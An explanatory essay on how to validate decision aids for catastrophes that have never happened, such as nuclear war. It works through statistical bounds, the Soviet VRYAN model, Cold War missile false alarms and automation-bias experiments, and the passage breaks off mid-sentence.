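# Validating decision aids for catastrophes that have never happened

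## What validation means for an event that has never happened

A decision aid is a model, an index or an AI system whose output informs a person's decision. The output may be a warning, a probability, a damage estimate or a recommendation. People usually learn how far to trust an aid by comparing its past output with what then happened. A bank can check its credit scores against later defaults, and a hospital can check an infection alarm against which patients fell ill. For a nuclear exchange, an engineered pandemic or a new kind of attack, there are few past outcomes to compare with, or none. Governments and researchers have still built aids for these events, from Soviet computer models of the Cold War to present-day AI systems that answer questions on nuclear policy. These aids are meant to help prevent the events they cover, so the outcomes needed to test them will be missing for as long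 as those events are avoided.

### The terms, with a storm as the example

*Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) describes a computer model that is used when a hurricane is near. It predicts whether the sea will rise above a hazardous level at particular points on the US coast during a 48-hour forecast period. Gauges then record the actual water level, which is the ground truth, or observed outcome, for checking the prediction.

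Verification means checking that a program correctly does what its designers specified. For the storm model, a programmer can run the code on a simple problem with a known solution and compare the results. Validation means checking that the model matches the world well enough for a stated use. If the use is deciding whether to evacuate a town, a ten-centimeter error may not matter, but a two-meter error certainly does. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (National Research Council, 2012) makes nearly the same distinction and adds that the intended use determines how accurate a model has to be.

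The context of use is the decision, user and conditions for which someone proposes to trust the aid. In Parker's example, the users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center who follow a set method, and the conditions are that the power is on and the climate is like today's. An untrained mayor reading the same map would be a different context of use, and the forecasters' good record does not show how well the mayor will do.

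A proxy is an observable event or quantity that people use in place of the catastrophe itself. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study that Congress required, gives missile testing as an example. Militaries do not test their missiles with nuclear payloads, so engineers fly them with inert ones and allow for the known differences.

A team can verify a simulation of nuclear war as thoroughly as it can verify payroll software, because verification doesn't require the catastrophe to have happened. Validation is harder, and how much harder depends on the kind of output the aid produces.

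### Likelihood, consequences and advice

A decision aid may estimate how likely the event is, predict its effects, or recommend how to respond. Evidence that an aid does one of these well is not evidence that it does the others well.

The evidence on consequences is comparatively good, at least for physical effects. Weapons scientists measured the effects of test explosions and calculated what they would do to buildings and people, and there are also records from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the National Academies committee listed fires, electromagnetic pulse, damage in modern cities and effects on climate as poorly understood. It gave the example of broken glass, which in the two Japanese cities covered an area nearly 16 times that of significant structural damage. Cold War planners never modeled glass injuries well because they did not consider them militarily significant. A damage model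 from that period could therefore be good enough for deciding whether a weapon would destroy a target, but badly wrong about how many people would need surgery. Social and political consequences are even harder to assess, and analysts mostly rely on how people behaved in other disasters.

To estimate how likely a launch is, an analyst needs to identify occasions when one could have happened and count their outcomes. Knowing exactly what a warhead does to a city gives no information about whether anyone will launch it.

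Advice draws on both and is also hard to check in its own way. Knowing whether a recommendation was right would require comparing what happens if leaders follow it with what happens if they don't, and only one of these can be observed. Experts disagree even about the direction of some basic effects, such as whether buying more nuclear weapons or building missile defenses raises or lowers the risk. A recommendation also depends on values, which is why the National Academies committee held that risk analysis can inform a decision but cannot determine it.

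### What 81 quiet years can establish

On likelihood there is one hard fact, which is that no nuclear exchange has happened. Statisticians have a standard way of turning a clean record into a number. Suppose that each of n trials has the same chance p of producing the event, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no event in all n trials is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

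(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies the rule to proofreading. After 20 pages without a typo, the chance that a page contains one is probably under 15%, and after 200 pages it is probably under 1.5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged the rule on surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only death rates above about 3% with 95% confidence.

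The years from 1945 to 2026 make 81 trials, if each year counts as one. The upper bound is 3/81, or about 3.7% a year, which is a ceiling, not an estimate. A constant risk of 3.7% a year would mean a chance of about 31% in any decade, so the record is compatible with a very dangerous world, though also with a fairly safe one. In a chapter of *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, edited by Scouras, Martin Hellman puts the risk that nuclear deterrence fails at around 1% a year. The chance of 81 quiet years would have been about 44% at that rate and about 92% at 0.1% a year. Although the two rates differ by a factor of ten, the record favors the lower one by only roughly two to one. Bringing the ceiling down to 1% would take 300 quiet years. In the volume's opening chapter, Scouras judges the published estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war to be "of questionable validity" because they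 are either intuitive or come from very simple analyses.

The upper bound assumes a constant rate and independent years, and neither assumption holds. The rate has surely varied, since the number of nuclear states, the weapons and the warning systems have all changed, and only some years contained a crisis. With a varying rate, the calculation still limits the average over the 81 years, but it puts no limit on next year. The years are not independent because many of the same leaders and machines carry over from one to the next. The proper trial may be a crisis rather than a year. Andrew Bennett, in Scouras's volume, identifies twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated using them or might have considered it. Ten crises without nuclear use would only lower the upper bound to about 26% per crisis.

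The record is also subject to survivor bias, because only people who survive, in a society that still keeps statistics, can examine it. Let q be the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^81, and suppose that a fraction s of nuclear wars would leave someone able to do this calculation. The chance that such a person finds a clean record is then q/(q + s(1 − q)). If every war would leave such a person, s is 1 and the chance is still q. If none would, the expression equals 1 whatever the risk was, and a clean record is no evidence of safety. Values of s in between require a smaller correction. With s at one in ten, the ceiling rises from 3.7% to about 6.3% a year. Survivor bias therefore hardly matters for a limited regional war, which would leave plenty of people to count, but for a war that ended civilization it would remove nearly all of the record's value as evidence.

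### Advice that removes its own evidence

Suppose an aid issues ten warnings over several decades, each correctly stating that the chance of disaster is 50% if no one acts. Each time, leaders act and reduce the chance to 5%. There is then a 60% chance that the record shows ten warnings and no disaster. An aid that generated ten warnings from noise would have the same record. A calibration score, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events occur, would be equally poor for both aids, and the better one would appear to have raised only false alarms.

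Medical researchers learn what happens without a treatment by withholding it at random from some patients, but no government will ignore randomly chosen nuclear warnings to learn what happens without a response.

The effect also works in the other direction. The National Academies committee pointed out that if defenders underestimate the consequences of nuclear terrorism, they are likely to require fewer protective measures, which may make an attack more probable. The committee contrasted this with earthquakes. People can strengthen buildings in response to a seismic forecast, but the forecast does not affect the fault, whereas it may affect what an adversary does. A partial remedy is to record beforehand what the aid predicts under each option, including intermediate steps that can be checked within days, such as whether the other side will disperse its bombers. This tests the aid's predictions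 about the crisis but not about the war.

### Whether anyone can validate a model of an open system

Some scientists doubt that validation in the full sense is possible even where data exist. Rykiel (1996) noted in *Testing ecological models* that the literature described validation sometimes as essential and sometimes as impossible. The standard statement of the second position is *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994). It concerns models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including those used to argue for the long-term safety of a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a prediction that nobody could wait to check.

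"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (Oreskes et al., 1994) uses "verification" more strictly than engineers do, to mean establishing that a model is true. It argues that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof. In its example, a person promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds nobody home because there has been a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete, because it didn't account for something outside the system. Models of the natural world are open in the same way. A groundwater model needs values for every block of rock, but geologists have measured only some of them, usually at a much smaller scale.

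A model that agrees with the data may still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel. A correct prediction therefore doesn't prove that a model is true, just as finding someone at home doesn't prove that it is raining, even if they always stay home when it rains. A model that fits the past may also fail later, either because small errors in the inputs grow or because the system changes. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared the predictions of groundwater models with what later happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that data can confirm a model only in part, that the chief value of models is to guide further study, and that the same no doubt applies to many models in biology, economics and artificial intelligence.

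Parker shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks that confirming the model is the wrong goal. Modelers simplify on purpose, so they usually know that a model is false as a complete description. They can instead test whether it is adequate for a purpose. In Parker's more demanding version, adequacy means that users of a given kind, applying the model in a given way and under given conditions, are very likely to achieve the purpose. One lucky success does not establish that, and success at a different task may be irrelevant.

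This view is the more useful one for anyone who has to make a decision, but it does not supply the missing outcomes. Forecasters can check whether "very likely" is true of a surge model because hurricanes come every year, but nobody can do the same for a model of nuclear war. Parker's view does allow a narrower question than whether the model is right. Tests of silos, missiles and warheads may partly answer whether it correctly estimates how many missiles would survive a given attack. But the National Research Council committee warned that errors measured under familiar conditions are a risky guide to untested ones, which may involve physical effects that the model handles badly. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, also argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for a purpose can stop being a good test when the people who generate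 data are separate from those who use them. Similarly, the builders of a crisis model may never meet the official who consults it, and so may not know which purpose to test it for.

### What the National Academies concluded about nuclear risk

The 2023 study is the fullest official treatment of these problems for nuclear weapons. The committee reviewed the methods others use to estimate the risk but did not estimate it itself. In its concluding chapter, it found a "fundamental lack of direct evidence" about nuclear war and nuclear terrorism.

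Analysts rely heavily on expert judgment, and for some parts of the problem they often have nothing else. The National Academies committee described how this judgment goes wrong. People overestimate the probability of events that are easy to imagine. They also tend to find a detailed story more probable than a bare one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. This is a particular hazard when experts judge scenarios for how a war might start. Analysts can score experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, but the committee thought it an open question whether there have been enough nuclear events for such scoring to be useful in this field.

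The National Academies committee also thought that a single overall risk figure "may have little or no policy relevance". Such a figure has to cover every route to war. The committee named seven classes of routes (preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorized and misinformed), said that the list was not exhaustive, and warned that leaving out a class makes the total too low. Comparing options is often more useful, for example to judge which of two security measures cuts the risk of theft more, or which sites inspectors should visit first. A comparison can still be right when the total is wrong, because a route to war that the analyst has overlooked may affect both options alike. It fails if one of the options opens that route. The committee added that analysts generally need an absolute figure to compute a relative one, so the comparison still depends on a weak estimate.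 *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), from the second phase of the National Academies study, gives identifying the decision that the analysis is meant to inform as the first principle of good risk analysis.

The 2023 committee also thought decisions in a nuclear crisis may not suit AI, because the data are so limited. AI systems have improved enormously since then, but no nuclear war has occurred to provide an outcome to check them against, and greater ability alone does not provide one. The committee did see a role for AI in surveillance and warning, communications, and challenging human judgment during exercises.

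### Substitutes for a track record

Without outcomes, people who build or buy such aids fall back on other kinds of evidence:

- A simulation works out what would follow from a set of assumptions, and is as good as those assumptions.
- Tests of parts check a sensor, a missile or a piece of code under conditions where ground truth is available.
- Proxies and data from similar events, such as reactor accidents or ordinary terrorism, supply real outcomes at the price of an argument that the resemblance is close enough.
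- Near misses and false alarms show how people and machines behaved on the way to a disaster that did not occur, although the faults they exposed may since have been repaired.
- A backtest runs the aid on past events and compares its output with what happened.
- Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or estimates from specialists, puts numbers on questions for which there are no data.
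- A wargame, in which players make the choices in a simulated conflict, can turn up courses of action that planners had missed, but it does not give their probabilities.
- A red team, a group assigned to attack a plan or system as an adversary would, can prove that a weakness exists and cannot prove that none is left.
- Consistency checks look for contradictions among an aid's own answers, for instance when a user words the same question in two ways, and they require no outcome at all.

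## The Soviet computer model that warned of a surprise attack

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began running a computer model to get early warning of an American nuclear attack. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly top-secret study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board did not have the model's individual data and relied on intelligence reporting. Censors have blacked out many of the study's sources.

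### How the model worked

According to the Board, the KGB told the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that the agency could no longer assess the balance of power without a model. Western technology was advancing and relations with the United States had become more complex. The Politburo approved the project, and military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted elements. The elements reportedly came from the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets judged decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data. The State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the budget, the labor pool, natural resources and currency reserves.

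The output was a single number for Soviet strength, on a scale that fixed American strength at 100. The Board gives no formula, but the simplest one that fits its description is a ratio of weighted sums:

R = 100 × (Σ wᵢsᵢ) / (Σ wᵢuᵢ)

Here sᵢ and uᵢ are the Soviet and American amounts of element i, and wᵢ is its weight. The KGB's experts believed that the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at a score of 60, though they preferred 70, and they treated 40 as the critical threshold. The Politburo reportedly received monthly reports. Some in the KGB at first expected technical progress to raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

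If the model's score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage, a preemptive Soviet attack would follow within a few weeks. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and thought the model was apparently not linked to any military plan.

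### The step that had no evidence

Getting from the database to a warning took three claims:

1. The Soviet Union is much weaker than the United States.
2. A much stronger United States would be tempted to attack.
3. An attack is therefore close.

The KGB could partly check the claim of weakness by counting missiles and factories. Its pessimism may even have been right on the narrow military question. Drawing on American simulations that approximated VRYAN, the Board estimated that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. The overall score was much harder to check because nobody can observe a country's total "power". No data could show how to set the weights, such as how many tanks should count as much as a given currency reserve.

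KGB analysts had no evidence for the claim about temptation. They assumed it before they began, and their database could not confirm or refute it because it only compared strengths. Earlier Soviet leaders had taken a different view. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that the leaders after Stalin had regarded America's political and social structure as the best guarantee against an unprovoked first strike (cited in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA; Fischer, 1997).

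The claim that an attack was close had no support either, since a country can be weaker than its rival for decades without being attacked. The thresholds looked precise, but the United States had never launched a first strike at any score, so there could be no data for setting the danger line at 40 rather than 25 or 55. Fischer describes a computer-based KGB estimate from early 1981 as a long-range forecast that the Politburo responded to as if a hurricane were about to hit.

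VRYAN in effect measured strength as a substitute for intention, which is harder to observe. A secret American decision to attack would not have changed the score, but an American economic boom would have lowered it, even with no change in the Soviet Union or in anyone's plans. If total American strength grew by a third while Soviet strength stayed the same, the score would drop from a safe 60 to 45.

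### One war as the whole training set

The specialists who chose VRYAN's elements were generalizing from examples, as a machine-learning model does from its training set, and apparently from only one war, which began with Germany's surprise invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. Fischer describes how Stalin had received many accurate warnings of the invasion and explained them away, and suggests that this is why the KGB made worst-case assumptions when it later searched for signs of an American attack.

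The invasion is a good reason to take warnings seriously, but it is weak evidence about when strong countries attack weak ones. It is a single case, and the Soviets remembered it because the attack happened. Learning whether superiority leads to attack also requires cases in which a stronger country held back. The factors that decide who wins a long war may also differ from those that decide whether a country starts one. Japan had a far smaller economy than the United States when it attacked in December 1941, so a model that predicted attacks only from stronger countries would have missed that attack.

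The Board suspected that a numerical model especially appealed to the Soviet leaders of the time, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. It offered an apparently scientific measure of a confusing situation. But the KGB could not test VRYAN the way engineers test a pressure gauge against known pressures, because it had no known cases of the United States being tempted to attack.

### How a demand for signs produced them

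In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its senior officers that the new US administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The KGB then ordered its stations abroad to look for signs of these preparations. The program is usually called RYAN, but the Board uses the name VRYAN for both the program and the computer model.

The KGB asked for military plans and for reports on blood drives, slaughterhouses, banks, and movements of gold, jewelry and rare paintings. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. A KGB catalog from November 1984 lists 292 indicators, some of which concern the White House parking lot. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German intelligence files with commentary by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, includes a translation of the catalog.

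None of the political officers working on the program in the London station believed an attack was imminent, according to the Board, but they sent what Moscow asked for. In March 1984 the station sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked strategically important. It also reported a local blood donor campaign, which headquarters praised as especially interesting. The KGB had expected the price of blood to rise before a war, but Fischer points out that British donors are not paid.

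Reports to Moscow normally didn't name specific sources, so a reader there could not easily tell a newspaper story from a spy's discovery. The reports made the leaders more anxious, and they demanded more reports. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called this a vicious circle.

A sign is evidence of a coming attack only if it is more common before attacks than at other times. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 292 indicators has a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary two-week period. Moscow would receive about 15 signs of war every two weeks even if no attack were coming. Schaefer and colleagues found no indication that the KGB or its East German partners had weighted the indicators, and could not tell whether any particular number of them would have counted as a warning. The two services apparently never fully dealt with the risk of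 false positives. They had good agents inside NATO headquarters, who supplied details of its procedures for detecting an attack by the Soviet bloc. The services declared that these procedures could also serve an attack, rather than taking them as a sign that NATO was worried about its own defense.

### How much the model mattered in 1983

Relations between the superpowers were tense in the fall of 1983. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missile launches later that month, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. From November 7 to 11, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The Board concluded that at least some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing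 to preempt or answer a real strike launched under cover of the exercise. Soviet doctrine favored striking first if an attack seemed imminent, so a false warning could have started a war.

It is much less clear that VRYAN contributed to the alert. The Board wrote that the model's influence on the Politburo was not clear. CIA analysts had at first judged only that the model's existence was "likely". The score of 45 dates from 1984, after the exercise. Later retellings are more confident. Blank (2021), in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, blames the near-war largely on Soviet software and counts the 292 indicators among the model's 40,000 factors. But the catalog of those indicators dates from five years after the model, and although the Board mentions that trivial field reports were entered into a database, it does not make clear whether that database produced the score.

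Historians also disagree about how close war was. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used archives from across the former Soviet bloc and found that the RYAN intelligence effort was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer. Miles also quotes Andropov telling the head of East German state security in July 1981 that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". If Andropov meant this, he privately doubted the assumption behind the collection program he had launched. Fischer argued in 1997 that the fear was genuine. In the later commentary on the East German files, Fischer still thought so but admitted to having been "mesmerized" by the stark tone of the KGB cables.

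Miles makes a strong case that the top leaders did not come close to war, but he doesn't show that the computer model was never running or that local commanders were calm. His case also doesn't change the fact that VRYAN's central assumption had no evidence behind it, whether or not anyone acted on the score.

### Checks the KGB could have made

The KGB could have found this fault without a nuclear war by backtesting the model. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and was still far ahead during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but it did not attack the Soviet Union in any of those years. If the model had scored those years below 40, it would have given a false alarm year after year, while scores above 40 would not have reflected the nuclear superiority that was supposed to tempt the Americans.

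If 20 of those years had scored below 40, and such a score really meant an even chance of attack within a year, the probability of 20 years without an attack would have been about one in a million. By the method used earlier for the 81 years without nuclear war, 20 years without an attack rule out only a constant risk above about 14% a year. The backtest could therefore have shown that a low score did not mean an attack was close, but not that the United States was harmless.

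A defender of the model could reasonably have objected that the accurate missiles of the 1980s made a disarming strike possible in a way that the bombers of 1948 did not. But the model would then have needed to measure how many Soviet weapons would survive an attack, which depends little on the labor pool or currency reserves.

The KGB could also have varied the weights and inputs to see how far the score moved. If the data overstated Soviet strength by an eighth, the true score was 40 rather than 45, which was the critical threshold. If the data understated it by a quarter, the true score was 60, which the experts considered safe. Errors of that size are easy to make when combining 40,000 dissimilar items. To test the field reports, the KGB could have had officers count the same indicators in a country that nobody suspected of planning a war, such as Sweden. Blood drives there would have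 shown that blood drives in London were weak evidence of preparations for an attack.

The Board proposed another check that requires no past outcomes, this one for American analysts. In 1984 the analysts had stated flatly that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war. The Board thought they should have listed each plausible explanation of Soviet behavior, with a rough probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. The KGB could have done the same with the American military buildup, which might have been preparation for an attack, an attempt to gain bargaining power, or a response to Soviet missiles. VRYAN's score would have been equally low under all three explanations.

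Soviet leaders had expected an attack for more than two years, and the Board thought that its failure to arrive was probably the main reason they began to reconsider in the fall of 1984. When the acting head of the London station raised the collection program with a senior colleague in Moscow the following January, the colleague replied with an expletive. The program was slower to change. According to Schaefer and colleagues, the KGB had created a new division for it in July 1984, with 300 posts. Fischer writes that the Soviets did not cancel the program until November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

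## Missile warning systems and their record of false alarms

Missile warning requires much less guesswork than VRYAN did, because its sensors detect rockets that are already burning, whereas VRYAN tried to judge how tempted a rival was to attack. No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so every alarm of such an attack has been false, and would have been false however good the equipment was. The long record of these systems therefore shows how often they go wrong when nobody is attacking, but it includes no real attack for them to detect.

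### From sensor to president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes the American system of the time. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile minutes later. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, so each can check the other. Computers analyze the data and send the results to command posts, where officers interpret them.

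NORAD, a joint US–Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, ran the main post. It sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's command center and its backup in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to these three posts, but data from all other sensors reached them only through NORAD. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine less. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, as saying that a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

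Officers assessed a possible attack in up to three levels of conference, each with more senior people on the line. They held 78 first-level conferences in 1979, and another 69 in the first half of 1980, to assess detections that might have threatened North America. They held 3,703 more for routine reasons, such as a change in a sensor's position. Hart and Goldwater counted only four cases in 1979 and 1980 that reached the second level, the threat assessment conference. Nobody had ever convened the third level, which brings in the president.

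False alarms are common partly because sensors sensitive enough not to miss a launch also pick up other sources of heat in the atmosphere and on the ground. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 the sensors correctly detected four Soviet missiles on a training launch, but one appeared to be heading for the United States, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors. NORAD estimated that faulty equipment also produced false messages two or three times a year, but it kept no records of these before June 1980.

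### Three alarms

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack because a test scenario simulating a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes the memorandum in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter. The scenario was designed to imitate a real attack, and the staff could not immediately tell that it was false. But the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the radars, which were working normally, detected none and the satellites had recorded no launches. Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who had direct lines from some of the sensors, noticed the mismatch within a minute, and the threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes. Ten fighters still took off, as did the president's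 airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

Brown concluded that the system had worked as designed. But according to the headline of another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, which he wrote to reassure a president. The technical cause is also less certain than it sounds, because NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the precise failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. After the incident, it got a separate test facility for $16 million.

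The next serious alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. A display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The command's officers telephoned NORAD, whose screens showed no missiles. A few minutes later the command's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen then showed 200 missiles and, shortly afterwards, 220 that had supposedly all landed, as Brown reported in *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980).

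Officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the attack data differed from post to post. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically set off other precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as a result.

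The fault was in the equipment that passed messages between the posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly turned some of the zeros into 2s. NORAD's own display showed no attack because it received its data by another route. After June 3, NORAD installed a program to catch a repeat, but the program failed to stop the same error on June 6, when staff were running the system in the same configuration to find the cause. The bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD later changed the format of the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning.

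The third alarm came on September 26, 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile, and then four more, while Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds caused the false alarm, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections did not. Outside analysts think that the sun, the clouds above the US missile fields and the satellite had lined up near the autumn equinox, so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background sunlight.

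Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he judged it false. According to *Nuclear false alarm* (Physics Today), his main reason was that the United States would have started a war with a barrage, not five missiles. That assumption was reasonable, but no nuclear war had ever tested it. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. However, the radars could not have detected missiles until some minutes after launch, so the lack of radar detections was at first only weak evidence of a false alarm. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) judges that the system could probably detect a massive attack but was unreliable for smaller ones. The sensors would therefore have had trouble detecting a small attack, and if they did detect one, an officer who reasoned as Petrov did could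 easily have dismissed the warning.

### How much an alarm should change the odds

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows why a second source matters so much. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that on any given day the chance of an attack is one in a million, that a sensor detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000. Then

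P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. In 100 million such days there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. The alarm makes an attack nearly 10,000 times more probable than it was, and yet the alarm is still 99% likely to be false.

An alarm is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900 times as likely during an attack as on a quiet day, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900. The first alarm raises the odds from one in a million to about 0.0099. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also gives an alarm, the odds rise to 0.0099 × 9,900, or about 98 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%. If the second sensor is working and detects nothing, the probability falls to about one in 10,000. This is why it was such strong evidence against an attack in November 1979 that the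 radars and satellites detected nothing.

A second sensor with the same fault as the first adds no evidence, because it would give the alarm whether or not there was an attack. The probability of an attack therefore remains about 1%. In June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon both showed missiles, but the same faulty machine had supplied both. Even a small overlap in faults makes a second alarm much weaker evidence. If one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that also triggers the second, two alarms together give only about a 49% probability of an attack.

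The result also depends on the starting probability. If a crisis had raised the chance of an attack to one in a thousand, a single alarm would raise it to about 91%. No one can check that starting figure against outcomes, for the same reasons that the risk of nuclear war is hard to estimate. A Soviet officer who took VRYAN's falling score seriously would have had reason to start with a higher probability than Petrov did, and might have concluded from the same screen that the attack was real. The National Security Archive summarizes criticism by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the American alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with high tension or real Soviet missile tests.

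### What ordinary launches can test

The false alarm rate is the easiest of these numbers to measure, because there are many days without an attack. But it changes whenever engineers repair or replace part of the system, so old counts may no longer apply. GAO testified in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the problems behind its false reports but that the false reports had continued.

Analysts can also check detection against ground truth, but only for ordinary launches, such as missile tests and satellite launches. They can compare what flew with what the sensors recorded. If a system detected 300 such launches without a miss, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate for such launches.

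A mass attack would differ from the peacetime conditions in which warning systems have operated. The attacker might launch hundreds of missiles and decoys at once while trying to blind the sensors or feed false data into the network. Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine-launched missiles could destroy a large part of the ground-based sensors and command posts. The separate test facility let engineers test the software under heavy simulated loads without endangering the live system, but a simulation includes only the tactics its designers have thought of.

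The same limit applies to the officers' judgment. In June 1980 they rejected the data partly because it didn't look like an attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have coped with a real attack that came after stray and erroneous data. An enemy who had read about the incident could arrange for such data to precede an attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would eventually lead officers to ignore a real one.

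### The operator as part of the system

After each American false alarm, officials took comfort that people had overruled the machines. But if people are the safeguard, their behavior needs testing as much as the chips do. One known weakness is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a person's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. It can lead people to follow the system even when other information contradicts it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defense missiles killed three people. The missiles' identification system had failed, and the usual practice of defaulting to automated settings made the error easier to miss.

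One undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 warning indicators and less than two minutes to decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. One group had only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment, manipulated by the experimenter, that supposedly came from a military AI system. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI had been reliable throughout for one of the two groups that saw its assessments, and had made one glaring error for the other.

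In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first. Of the participants who had seen only a reliable AI, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail. The groups were small, and these percentages correspond to about 11, 3 and 4 people. Most participants reported no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human analyst, so some of the effect may be deference to any confident adviser, not to AI in particular.

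The finding about earlier failures is the most useful one for training. It also suggests that operators of a very reliable system, who will rarely see it fail, may need staged failures to stay alert. But the fifth crisis tested only whether people resisted bad advice, not whether those who had seen a failure would also reject a correct warning, as Brown feared.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment on a simpler task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct, and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still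 in testing.

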